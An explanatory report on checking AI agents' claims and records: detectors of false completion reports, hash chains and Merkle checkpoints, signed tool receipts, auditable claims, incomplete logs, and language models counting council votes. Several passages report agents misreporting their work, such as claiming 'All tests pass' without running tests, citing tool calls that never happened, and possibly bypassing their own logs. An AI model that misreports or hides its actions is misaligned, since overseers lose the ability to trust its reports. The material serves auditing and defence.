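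AI checkers can do some of the comparing. Yang and colleagues built one, FaithDetector, on GPT-6 Astra and gave it instructions based on the kinds of false claims they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Judges of security reports similarly missed omissions until they had specific questions. The researchers scored the detector against their own labels, which may contain some of the same mistakes.

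Xu and colleagues tried to prevent false reports while the agent was still working. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three small open models to estimate the risk of a false completion claim. When the risk was high, the system told the agent to review its evidence and correct itself. This cut unfaithful reports by 40.6% on average. People who use a proprietary model through its maker's product cannot see its internal activity, so only the maker could add such a check.

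A better closing report for the grant might read "Full amount paid, payment receipt attached. Survey not opened." That report would be truthful, but the grant would already have been paid. When an action is hard to reverse, as a payment is, the harness should require the evidence before it runs the tool.

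## What hashes, signatures and timestamps can prove

An agent's log is good evidence about its final report only if nobody has altered the log after it was written. Hashes and signatures can reveal such changes, and timestamps help show that a record existed by a given time.

### A hash chain for the grant decision

Suppose the committee's software writes four log entries: the motion, the condition, the roll call and the result. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry depends on the entry itself and on the hash before it:

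h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the text of entry i, h_i is its hash, and the two bars mean "followed by". H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0, which can be all zeros. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

Now suppose someone deletes the condition. The table shows what happens when a checker recomputes the chain.

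| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Motion: approve the grant | h_1 = H(h_0 \|\| motion) | h_1, unchanged |
| Condition: a survey is done first | h_2 = H(h_1 \|\| condition) | none |
| Roll call: seven names and votes | h_3 = H(h_2 \|\| roll call) | H(h_1 \|\| roll call), different |
| Result: carried 4–3 | h_4 = H(h_3 \|\| result) | different, because the hash before it changed |

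If the culprit removed the condition but left the other stored hashes alone, the checker finds a mismatch at the roll call.

However, computing a hash requires no secret, so whoever holds the log can delete the condition, recompute the last two hashes and store the new values. The shortened chain is then consistent, and a reader who has only this log cannot tell that it once had four entries.

A checkpoint solves this problem. h_4 depends on all four entries, so it can serve as a checkpoint for the whole log. If the software emails h_4 to all seven members when the meeting closes, any of them can later see that the shortened chain ends in a different value. The checkpoint does not reveal what is missing, so someone also needs a second copy of the log to find out. Nor can the checkpoint expose changes made before the email went out or, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out,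 events that nobody logged.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a chain with and without checkpoints. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. The chain alone exposed all but the change to the final entry, which has no later entry to check it against. They then wrote ten alternative versions of the log, each with a consistent chain. The chain alone exposed none of these, while comparison with published checkpoints exposed all ten. The first result therefore applies only to an intruder who doesn't recompute the later hashes.

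A record's hash can also change even when its meaning stays the same. "4–3" with a dash and "4-3" with a hyphen have unrelated hashes, so two systems that correctly recorded the same vote could appear to have recorded different results. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, therefore recommends converting every event to one fixed format before hashing it, with rules for things like character encoding, timestamps and attachments.

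### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

To check one entry against the end of a hash chain, a checker has to work through every entry after it. A Merkle tree shortens the work by combining hashes in pairs.

```
              root = H(P || Q)
             /                \
     P = H(A || B)        Q = H(C || D)
      /       \            /       \
     A         B          C         D
     |         |          |         |
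  motion   condition  roll call   result
```

Suppose a member holds the root as her checkpoint and wants to confirm that the log contains the condition. The log's operator sends her the condition's text and two hashes, A and Q.

1. She hashes the condition to get B.
2. She joins A and B and hashes them to get P.
3. She joins P and Q, hashes them and compares the result with her root.

If the values match, the condition was in the log when the software computed that root, and she has confirmed this without seeing the roll call. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 2^20 entries (1,048,576) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

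*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, requires one prefix before an entry and a different one before a pair of hashes. Without the prefixes, someone could present a pair of hashes as an entry.

### Proving that a log has only grown

An auditor with an old checkpoint can also check that every entry the log held at that time is still there, without rereading the entries. Suppose she saved the root after the roll call, when the log had three entries and the root was H(P || C). Once the software adds the result, the root becomes H(P || H(C || D)). The operator sends her P, C and D, and she checks that H(P || C) matches her saved root and that H(P || H(C || D)) matches the new one.

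1. She computes H(P || C), which must equal the root she saved.
2. She computes H(P || H(C || D)), which must equal the new root.

If both match, the first three entries are unchanged and the operator has only added to the log. If someone had removed the condition in between, nobody could feasibly find hashes that passed both comparisons. For a log of n entries, this proof needs at most log2(n) + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up. For 2^20 entries, that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

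A dishonest operator could still keep two logs. The dissenters might see one with the condition while the purchasing agent sees one without it, and each log would pass its checks. People can discover this only by comparing checkpoints. Laurie and colleagues say that, because of this weakness, users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

### From lab notebooks to public logs

Research on these methods began with the problem of proving a document's date. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) uses the laboratory notebook as its model. The notebook's numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert a page later, a safeguard that digital files lack.

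Haber and Stornetta proposed sending a time-stamping service only a document's hash, because sending the document would expose its contents. The service adds the time, signs both and returns them. A dishonest service could still sign a false date, so Haber and Stornetta had the service include details of the previous customer's request in each certificate. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert it into a sequence already recorded in other customers' certificates. The remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of certificates longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

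Their second scheme needs no central service. The document's hash determines which users must sign it as witnesses, so the author cannot choose them. If a tenth of users would lie about the date and the scheme requires 20 witnesses, a forger would have to try about 10^20 versions of the document to find one whose witnesses were all liars.

The company Surety has used the chained version since 1995 and prints its latest hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). Anyone who keeps the newspaper can check Surety's records against a printed hash that Surety cannot change.

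A timestamp shows only the latest date at which a document could have been written. If the committee's clerk timestamps the draft minutes on the evening of the meeting, nobody can later insert the condition and claim that it was in that draft. But the clerk could have written the draft a week earlier. A follow-up paper, *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992), explains that to prove it was written after a given moment, a document has to mention something that nobody could have predicted before then, such as a newspaper headline from that day.

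Commercial timestamping services now follow the RFC 3161 standard, signing a document's hash together with the time. OpenTimestamps instead puts hashes into Bitcoin's public ledger. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), an experiment on AI-written software, used both. When the researchers checked their 76 OpenTimestamps proofs, 71 had reached the ledger. A clerk who relies on such a service needs to check later that the proof is complete.

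*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes how to protect logs on a computer that an intruder might later take over. The computer uses a secret key to compute a code for each log entry, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in after the roll call finds only the key for the next entry. Hashes cannot be reversed to recover earlier keys, so the intruder can write a false result but cannot forge a replacement for the condition already logged.

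Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that after a break-in, the computer will log whatever the intruder wants. Their method can reveal that someone deleted earlier entries, but only write-once hardware or a paper printout can prevent deletion. They also assume that the computer was trustworthy when the log began, since a dishonest owner could keep a copy of the first key.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach treat the log's operator as untrustworthy from the start and rely on auditors who collect checkpoints and demand proofs. They used a Merkle tree to make frequent auditing practical. To prove that one event was in a log of 80 million, a classic hash chain might need 800 MB of data, while their prototype needed 3 KB. The scheme works only if at least one auditor is honest and the operator cannot predict which entries will escape checking.

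Certificate Transparency, which Laurie and colleagues specify, applies this design to the certificates that browsers use to recognize websites. Public logs record the certificates, so a site's owner can watch for any she didn't request. The logs make a false certificate visible but don't stop anyone from issuing it. The system now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which adapts the design to record the actions of AI agents. A committee could publish its decisions in the same way, but someone who knew about the survey condition would still have to check them.

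### Signed tool outputs

A checkpoint protects a stored log, but an agent can also misreport a result as it passes it on. A signature from the tool itself can expose this. Suppose the purchasing agent looks up the grant in the committee's decision register, and the register signs these five items together:

- its own name
- the arguments, meaning the question asked: the decision on this grant
- the result: "Approved 4–3, on condition that a survey is done first"
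- the time
- a number that it will never use again

If the model changes any signed field, the signature no longer matches. Signing the tool's name and arguments along with the answer stops the agent from presenting an answer about another grant as the answer about this one. The time and the one-time number let a checker reject an old reply that somebody sends again. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a system that checks agents' requests before they run, applies the same protection against resent messages to messages from users. By default, it rejects a message whose timestamp is more than 300 seconds off or whose number it has seen before.

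The kind of key determines who can check the result. Anyone can check a public-key signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. Kodathala instead uses an HMAC, a faster code for which the sender and the checker share one key. As he acknowledges, anyone who can check the code could also have produced it, so an HMAC convinces the system's operator but not an outsider who distrusts the operator.

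The signature covers only the register's original sentence, not the model's paraphrase of it. If the agent tells a manager "The committee approved the grant", the signature on the longer original is still valid, but the manager never saw it. The harness could show her the signed original beside the paraphrase. Otherwise, some other system has to compare the two.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents a system that compares a model's claims with receipts for its tool calls. The harness runs each tool and creates a receipt with an HMAC, using a key the model cannot access. Basu tested the system by inserting errors into 1,200 otherwise correct responses. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. The check took less than 15 milliseconds per response. Errors inserted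 by a fixed method may be easier to find than the ones models make on their own.

A signature protects only the fields it covers. Basu's receipts include the number of results, but in his published formula the signature covers only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. Someone who could edit a stored receipt could therefore change the count without invalidating the signature. To detect this, a checker would have to recount the results in the original output.

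*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing into a separate program between the agent and its tools, so that a compromised agent cannot reach the key. The receipts also distinguish between calls that succeeded, failed, or never ran. In Maxwell's tests, the system rejected all 200 altered receipts.

Matching the receipts to the agent's prose was much harder. A small language model looks for claims that an action is complete, and the software then searches for a receipt that supports each one. This method classified 93.2% of 250 stored examples correctly. On 60 new examples with live tools, it caught 25 of the 26 unsupported replies but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. Maxwell also leaves out of scope tools that falsely report success, since their receipts would still have valid signatures.

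A valid signature also doesn't mean that a request was appropriate. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when hidden instructions trick an agent into calling a tool, the call gets the same valid signature as a call the user wanted. The purchasing agent's premature payment would also have had a valid signature. Signing the approvals themselves is a separate safeguard.

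### Signed summaries, Content Credentials and proofs of which model ran

The company that runs a notetaker could sign every summary it produces. A valid signature on "The committee approved the grant" would show that the sentence came from that company's system and that nobody had edited it since. The purchasing agent would then have known that it was reading a notetaker's draft and not the clerk's minutes, but the summary would still have lacked the condition.

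Some AI companies already sign part of their models' output, but outsiders cannot check the signatures. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs the intermediate reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, and Google does something similar for Gemini 3. When a customer's software sends the reasoning back in a later request, the company can check that it is genuine. In the experiment on AI-written software, the model's provider did not publicly sign its responses, so the researchers could not prove that they had made no extra, undisclosed requests.

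Content Credentials, a standard that the industry coalition C2PA maintains, are signed statements about how someone made a file and with what tools. Each statement contains a hash of the file, which ties it to those exact bytes. If the committee's recorder added credentials to its audio file, a listener could check which device or program had signed the file and whether the file had changed since. Minutes drafted from the recording would need their own credentials because they would be a new file.

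Harmless handling can break this link. Kodathala notes that messaging platforms strip the credentials and that re-encoding a file invalidates the hash. In his tests on images, an ordinary digital signature verified in all 25 trials on the untouched file and in none after compression, resizing, cropping or a screenshot, so a failed check doesn't prove tampering. He instead prints a code in a QR image, which a phone can still read after such handling. The code verified in 94% of trials on average, but it failed in 8% of trials on untouched images.

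W3C PROV is a standard vocabulary for describing where something came from. With it, a council could state that the minutes derive from a certain transcript, that a certain model drafted them and that a named officer edited them. PROV doesn't secure these statements, so the council would have to sign or log them separately. Even then, the signature would show only who made the statements, not that the officer had read the draft carefully.

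A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced a text. The company proves that it ran a specified model on a specified input and got this output, without revealing the model's internal values. For the notetaker, this would rule out a cheaper substitute model and later editing. But Basu points out that a model can run exactly as designed and still produce a false statement. He also reports that one such proof system is thousands of times slower than running the model alone, and that another takes minutes per request. A link to the roll call would be more useful to the committee and take almost no effort to add.

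### What logs for agents cost

Several groups published tamper-evident logs for AI agents in 2026. They mostly combine the older methods. *NovaFabric* (2026), for example, signs the record of a whole agent session, gets an RFC 3161 timestamp for it and adds it to a Merkle tree.

Recording an AI agent's actions takes little time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder logs what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It also logs where the data, the code and any delegated task came from. In a test with 10,000 simulated events, recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took far longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the software was preparing a checkpoint.

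Other designs give similar results. *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 events per second on one processor core, or about 22 microseconds per event. That is 93 times as long as adding an item to an unprotected list takes, but far shorter than an agent's individual steps, which typically take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. In Kodathala's aiAuthZ, checking a request against the rules and logging the decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds.

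Publishing checkpoints can cost much more. Bindschaedler and colleagues published their checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. They measured the computing work on a test network and estimated prices for 100,000 events, arriving at one per second, on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a cheaper network built on top of it.

| Events per checkpoint | Time between checkpoints | Cost on the cheaper network | Cost on Ethereum |
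|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

Frequent checkpoints leave an intruder less time to rewrite recent entries before a checkpoint fixes their contents. But the grant committee needs only one checkpoint per meeting, which at these prices would cost about $7 on Ethereum or a quarter of a cent on the cheaper network.

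Most committees do not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider one worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on who will hold the checkpoints. Otherwise, they say, a time-stamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler, though they did not test either. The seven members could simply keep the emailed hash. Brömme also proposes a blockchain for agents' records, but gives no measurements, and warns that a compromised system could suppress the real message and put the hash of a harmless substitute on the ledger.

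### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

Suppose a former committee member asks the committee to erase how she voted. Deleting the roll call from a simple hash chain would look like tampering. Designers avoid this by leaving the text out of the chain and including only its hash. In the Merkle tree above, the software could delete the text of the roll call and keep its hash, C. The root would stay the same, and anyone could still verify the motion, the condition and the result.

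If the software stores the text only in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups. Schneier and Kelsey computed their chain from encrypted entries, so a checker could verify it without being able to read them. When a retention period ends, aiAuthZ clears the encrypted text, keeps the rest of the entry and logs the erasure as a new event.

The way a system creates its keys can undermine this. Agent Flight Recorder computes each event's key from a single key for its batch of events. Destroying one event's key is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can compute it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy or replace the batch key material. But destroying it makes every other event in the batch unreadable, unless the operator first encrypts those events again under a new key. The batch key comes from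 a master secret, so anyone who still has that secret could recreate the batch key.

The remaining hash can also reveal a short text. Seven named members can split 4–3 in only 35 ways, so someone who knows the names and the log's format could hash all 35 roll calls and see which hash matches C. The remedy is to add a long random number to the text before hashing it and to delete that number along with the text. Secret-ballot systems use random numbers in a similar way. The risk is greatest when a design keeps a plain hash, as aiAuthZ does, of content as predictable as a vote.

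Even a well-designed erasure may not meet every legal requirement. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that theirs satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They say compliance depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps the data, and whether remaining details, such as times and tool names, can still be linked to a person.

Crosby and Wallach's design lets an operator delete old events under an agreed rule, such as a seven-year limit, and prove that it deleted nothing else.

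After a record is erased, its hash can still confirm whether a surviving copy matches the original, but it cannot be used to recreate the text. A board that follows Clifford Chance's advice to delete its AI-generated material after approving the minutes could keep a hash of the transcript. If a director later produced a transcript containing a condition missing from the minutes, the board could compare hashes to tell whether it matched the original.

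## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

Recomputing a hash chain can show that nobody has changed its entries since the last checkpoint, but it can't reveal events that were never recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal of their Agent Flight Recorder, and *AuditWeave* assumes that the software records events honestly.

A log can lose entries even if nobody tampers with it. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and logs each decision in a hash chain. In five runs, Shaw set the database to confirm entries before saving them to disk and then crashed it. The crashes erased the records of seven decisions that the service had already sent out. Every chain still verified, because each had lost only its newest entries and the remaining links were intact. A checkpoint taken just before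 the crash could have exposed the loss.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Yue Zhao and colleagues work out what it would take to show that nothing is missing from a log. They start from the claim someone wants to check, because the same log can be enough for one claim and useless for another.

### What a claim has to specify

Their example is a firm that says of its AI agent that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this as it stands, because it doesn't say what counts as approval, which months it covers or where the evidence is. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when it fixes four things before anyone reads the evidence:

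- the policy, in a stated version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test, and no one needs to check a log to see that. The list adapts a rule from professional auditing that auditors must ask, before taking on a job, whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable.

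The firm's claim then becomes that whenever the agent emailed an attachment to someone outside the firm in March 2026, it complied with version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant on the firm's authorization server before the email goes out. The grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The new claim is narrower than the original. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, and it allows one approval for a batch of documents to the same recipient. If the firm passed the audit and then advertised the original claim, it would overstate the result.

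There are three possible verdicts.

- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each action met the policy.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the breach consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for that period.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds. The auditor then names the missing record.

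*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, applies a similar test to single actions. It proves that if a log lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can use that log to apply the rule, however many events it contains. For example, if a log of a million emails omits the recipients, nobody can tell from it whether any of the emails left the firm.

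### The case of the March emails

Zhao and colleagues invented the case as a teaching example and did not run an agent. It involves three logs, each with a different writer: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through. The auditor encounters five states of evidence.

- **State A:** The auditor has only the agent's settings, which allow email to any domain and include an approval step. Settings record no emails, so the claim is undecidable.
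- **State B:** For one email, the three logs agree. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment hash. This email met the policy, but the claim needs the same match for every other email in March.
- **State C:** The agent logged a click on a confirmation in its chat window, and the gateway delivered the email to a press address. The server's log is complete for the period and holds no matching grant. The claim is contradicted.
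- **State D:** The agent's entry for another email names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The missing hour might have contained the grant, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing.
- **State E:** The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it verifies. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The verdict on the fourth is undecidable.

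In State C, the click proves only that the agent's interface logged a confirmation under someone's account. The person may well have meant to send the email, and the verdict is consistent with that. But the policy requires a grant from the server, which the agent's own software cannot issue.

The claim covers only emails that the agent sent, so State E is not too lenient, even though an attachment left the firm and the server has no grant for it. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. A manager would want to investigate in any of these cases. To settle next time whether the agent sent an email, the gateway would have to record which program sent each one.

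### Why no rule can decide from the agent's log alone

The central proof compares two possible histories of the same month. A decision rule takes only the records as input, and it is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | a and b, both with grants | a and b with grants, c without one |
| Agent's log | a, b | a, b |
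| The claim that every email had a grant | true | false |

1. The logs are identical, so the rule must return the same verdict in both histories.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in history 1.
4. A sound rule can therefore return only "undecidable".

Signatures and hash chains don't change this. In history 2 the agent never wrote an entry for email c, so there was nothing to sign or hash. Both histories produce the same entries, hashes and checkpoint, so both logs pass verification, even if an outsider holds the checkpoint. In an experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a harness's own hash chain also verified on all 28 records that the harness had falsified while writing them.

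*Can ODRL Compliance Be Determined from Logs?* (Wang, 2026) makes the same argument about licences for using data, and suggests a check to run before a system goes live. Software could list the system's possible histories, group them by the records they would leave, and check whether the claim is either true for every history in a group or false for every one. If a group is mixed, the software would output one history where the claim is true and one where it is false, to show the designer what extra record is needed.

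An incomplete log can still be enough to answer some questions. In an example from *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026), the visible part of a log shows a route set to A at time 10, and nothing marks the log as complete. Nobody can tell which route was in force at time 20, because a hidden entry might have changed it to B. But the first route was A whether or not that entry exists. Similarly, an agent's log can be good evidence that it emailed a certain person without being evidence that it emailed nobody else.

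### One exception refutes a claim, but support needs a second writer

The gateway's log lists two emails in history 1 and three in history 2, so a rule can distinguish the two histories once this log is added to the records. If the server's complete log has no grant for email c, the claim is false in every history that fits the records. One email without a grant contradicts a claim about the whole month, even if other records are missing.

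To support a claim that no violation occurred, the auditor needs evidence that would have shown one. The agent's log can't provide this, because the agent could have left out an email. An independent party or system, such as an email gateway, can provide it by keeping its own log, if every relevant action has to pass through it. The auditor can then compare the two logs to find emails the agent didn't record, as well as emails it recorded that may never have gone out.

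The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the agent's software records that a person approved an email, the log could look the same even if nobody had approved it.

These conditions are necessary but don't guarantee support. For example, if an agent could reach a webmail site through its browser, the emails it sent there would not appear in either log.

The asymmetry is also smaller than it appears. State C contradicts the claim only if the server's log of grants is complete, and the server, like the agent, cannot prove that from its own log. The auditor eventually has to trust either a writer or a design that makes omissions difficult.

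Shaw tested one such design. The service saves each decision to disk before it answers and returns an error if it can't, so an agent set to wait for permission does not act. Across 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and full storage, the test program sent 155,946 requests. Every decision the program received was in the log. It could check this only because it kept its own list of the answers, which made it a second writer. The design doesn't cover tool calls that bypass the service.

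*HANSARD* (2026) proposes numbering events at points that an agent must pass through to act at all, such as tool calls and messages to other agents. Separate witness programs assign the numbers, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. The method works only on the channels that the witnesses monitor.

### How well the assumptions hold

The model in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* lets the audited party omit actions but not invent them. Agents do invent actions in their closing reports, however. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files. The log exposed that false report, but logs can also be misleading. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second deadline, when the agent's software would have stopped waiting, so the log contained permissions for calls that may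 never have run.

Without the assumption that the agent never invents entries, even more histories would fit the same records, so an undecidable claim would stay undecidable. Some contradictions would also become uncertain. In State C, the agent's own entry shows that the agent, rather than a person using its account, sent the email. If that entry might be false, State C becomes as uncertain as State E.

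A firm has little reason to invent an entry that incriminates it. Entries showing that an agent did something it should have done, such as opening the survey before every payment, are more suspect because a false one would help the firm. To check one, an auditor would have to look for the same event in the document store's log.

The model also depends on the second writer being accurate. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a monitoring service that observed 3,413 public addresses. For 74 of them, it received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its software would read. A hash of such a reading would be correct but might cover only the beginning of the content. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it excluded.

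Two writers may also miss the same things. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, n AI auditors whose misses have correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, three auditors are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and adding more never raises the equivalent above two. Two notetakers built on the same speech-recognition model would probably miss some of the same quietly spoken answers. Independence from the people involved also matters. The firm's own IT department runs the mail gateway, so a customer who distrusts the whole firm gains little from the second log.

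The model does not cover rules that depend on meaning. For example, a list of recipients and hashes cannot show whether an agent "discloses no identifying information". *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes one agent that is allowed to read confidential deal documents and another that is allowed to message a trading desk. A complete and accurate log of both agents' actions might still not show whether confidential information reached the traders. To show that, the log would also have to label the documents as confidential and record what each message was based on.

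Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method on real audits. They also leave out sampling, which auditors use when they can't check everything. "Undecidable" means the records do not settle the claim with certainty, so an auditor who matched 990 of 1,000 emails and lost the records for the other ten would have to call the claim undecidable, even though the evidence would be far better than none.

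### Applying the worksheet to minutes

The same worksheet can test the claim that "the minutes record every decision taken". Ontario law requires something close to this. Municipal bodies must record all resolutions, decisions and other proceedings in open and closed meetings, according to *Minutes*, a digest of cases from Ombudsman Ontario, the province's complaints watchdog. The worksheet for the seven-member funding committee might look like this.

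| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | This year's rules of procedure: the minutes give the exact wording and result of every motion put to a vote, whether it passed or failed |
| Actions and period | All votes at the committee's meetings, open and closed, from January to March |
| Records and writers | Approved minutes (the clerk, using an AI draft); a full recording of each meeting (kept by someone outside the clerk's office) |
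| Decision rule | Contradicted if a recording contains a motion that the minutes omit or misstate; supported if the recordings cover every meeting in full and every vote matches; otherwise undecidable |
| Out of reach | Decisions made outside meetings; what members understood by their votes |

The policy row matters most. The Township of Bonfield's minutes listed only the resolutions that passed, so they would satisfy a rule about adopted motions but not the one in this row. In Casselman, councillors agreed in private to proceed with an employment contract, and the minutes recorded neither a resolution nor a direction to staff. Whether such an agreement counts as a decision depends on its meaning. Ombudsman Ontario recommended that the council identify each item, vote on it formally and record the outcome, which would also let a checker count votes without interpreting the conversation.

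Without a recording, an investigator has to rely on participants' memories. Dubé (2025), in *Investigation into a meeting held by the London Transit Commission*, looked into a closed meeting whose minutes mentioned only two motions. His office interviewed all seven members to find out what else they had discussed. In a similar case in Hamilton, the people present could not give details and their accounts did not always agree.

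Recordings can also be incomplete, unclear or deleted. Welland's equipment did not work properly during a closed meeting, a township had a recording of only part of a session, and the sound in Niagara Falls was too poor to identify who made every statement. According to Ombudsman Ontario, Hamilton permanently deleted a committee recording after giving it to the investigators. Someone else should keep a copy of a body's meeting recordings, because a body that holds the only copy can destroy evidence that its minutes are wrong.

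Suppose the committee approved minutes that said "The committee approved the grant" and left out the survey condition. Anyone with the recording could contradict the claim that the record is complete by playing the motion. Supporting the claim would take far longer, because someone would have to go through every meeting in the period. The transcript behind the AI draft would not be enough, because the speech recognition may have missed a motion. If the committee deleted its recordings after approving the minutes, as Clifford Chance advises boards to do with AI-generated material, the claim might never be settled.

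## How a vote count can be checked without trusting the counter

A vote has only one correct count, unlike the minutes of a meeting, which two good clerks can write differently. Anyone who has the individual votes can add them up again, which makes the count one of the easiest parts of a record to check, though people still get it wrong.

### Wrong votes in human minutes

In March 2022 the city council of DeKalb, Illinois, voted 7–0 to reject its clerk's minutes of a February meeting. One alderwoman said the minutes included votes by absent members, according to Shaw Local's *More clerk controversy as DeKalb City Council criticizes ‘inaccurate’ records*.

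In October 2024 the mayor of Medicine Hat, Alberta, read out five errors in the minutes of a single council meeting, as reported in comtv.ca's *The Trash Panda’s Exclusive Video on Multiple Meeting Minutes Mistakes*. Three of the errors were votes recorded as 8–0 when the real counts were 6–2, 7–1 and 7–1. The minutes were right that all three motions had passed, but they left out four dissenting votes, three of them the mayor's. The county minutes that put "5/0" above a roll of three votes to two also erased dissent. Habit may explain these errors, since most council votes are unanimous and a clerk who expects that will usually be right.

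Like other case reports, these don't show how often clerks record votes incorrectly.

### How well language models read and count votes

Few researchers have tested language models on real council votes. The most relevant test is in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026). Gemini 3 Flash read machine transcripts of seven California council meetings, and a research assistant labelled the same transcripts by hand. The model and the assistant both found a vote on 50 matching items, and their counts agreed on 48 (96%).

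One disagreement was over a 4–3 vote in Santa Barbara. The assistant had recorded the three opponents as abstaining, but the official minutes show three noes, as the model had recorded. In the other case, from Compton, the assistant recorded four votes in favour, but the model put all four in the column for votes against. Martin and Venugopal call this a confusion of columns rather than a miscount, but software that relied on the model's entry would report a unanimous defeat.

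The 96% covers only votes that both readers found. The model missed 31 of the 133 issues on the assistant's list. Many of the 31 were single remarks from the public, but several were routine items such as batch approvals of uncontroversial business. Both readers also worked from the same transcripts, so if the speech recognition had missed a "no", they could have agreed on the wrong count.

The model was worse at names. In a larger sample of speakers, the surnames it gave matched the human labels 74% of the time when both gave a name. Where the two names were completely different, the model's name usually appeared elsewhere in the transcript, which suggests it had attached a real person's name to someone else's words. A model could therefore report a 4–3 vote correctly but list the wrong dissenters.

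Two studies of Portuguese councils used finished minutes instead of speech. In *CitiLink*, Silva, Evans and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash read 120 sets of minutes and identify whether each councillor voted for, against or abstained. It scored a macro F1 of 0.67 out of 1. F1 falls when a model reports something false or misses something true, and the macro version gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. This matters because only 161 of the 24,040 votes the model extracted were against. A program that marked every vote as in favour would agree with 94% of the model's labels but miss every vote against.

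In *VotIE*, Evans, Silvano and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark the words that stated the subject of each vote, the voters and the result. It scored 64.1%, against 93.2% for a small model trained on minutes from the same towns. Part of the gap came from strict scoring, which required the exact start and end of each phrase. With looser scoring, the figures were 79.5% and 95.9%. Invention was the larger problem, since 40% of Gemini's errors were items that the human annotators had not marked at all. However, Gemini coped better with unfamiliar writing, and beat another small model in all six towns when that model had not been trained on the town's minutes.

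Newer Gemini models would probably do better.

Adding up a short list of votes is easier than finding them. In *The Position Curse* (2026), medium and larger Qwen3.5 models counted lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models increasingly long rows of identical items. The typical model counted reliably up to about 50, and none did so beyond 627. Past its limit, a model usually failed abruptly, and some wrong answers were off by exactly 100. Letting models reason first did not raise the typical limit. A seven-member vote is well within these limits, but a show of hands at a large shareholders' meeting might exceed them.

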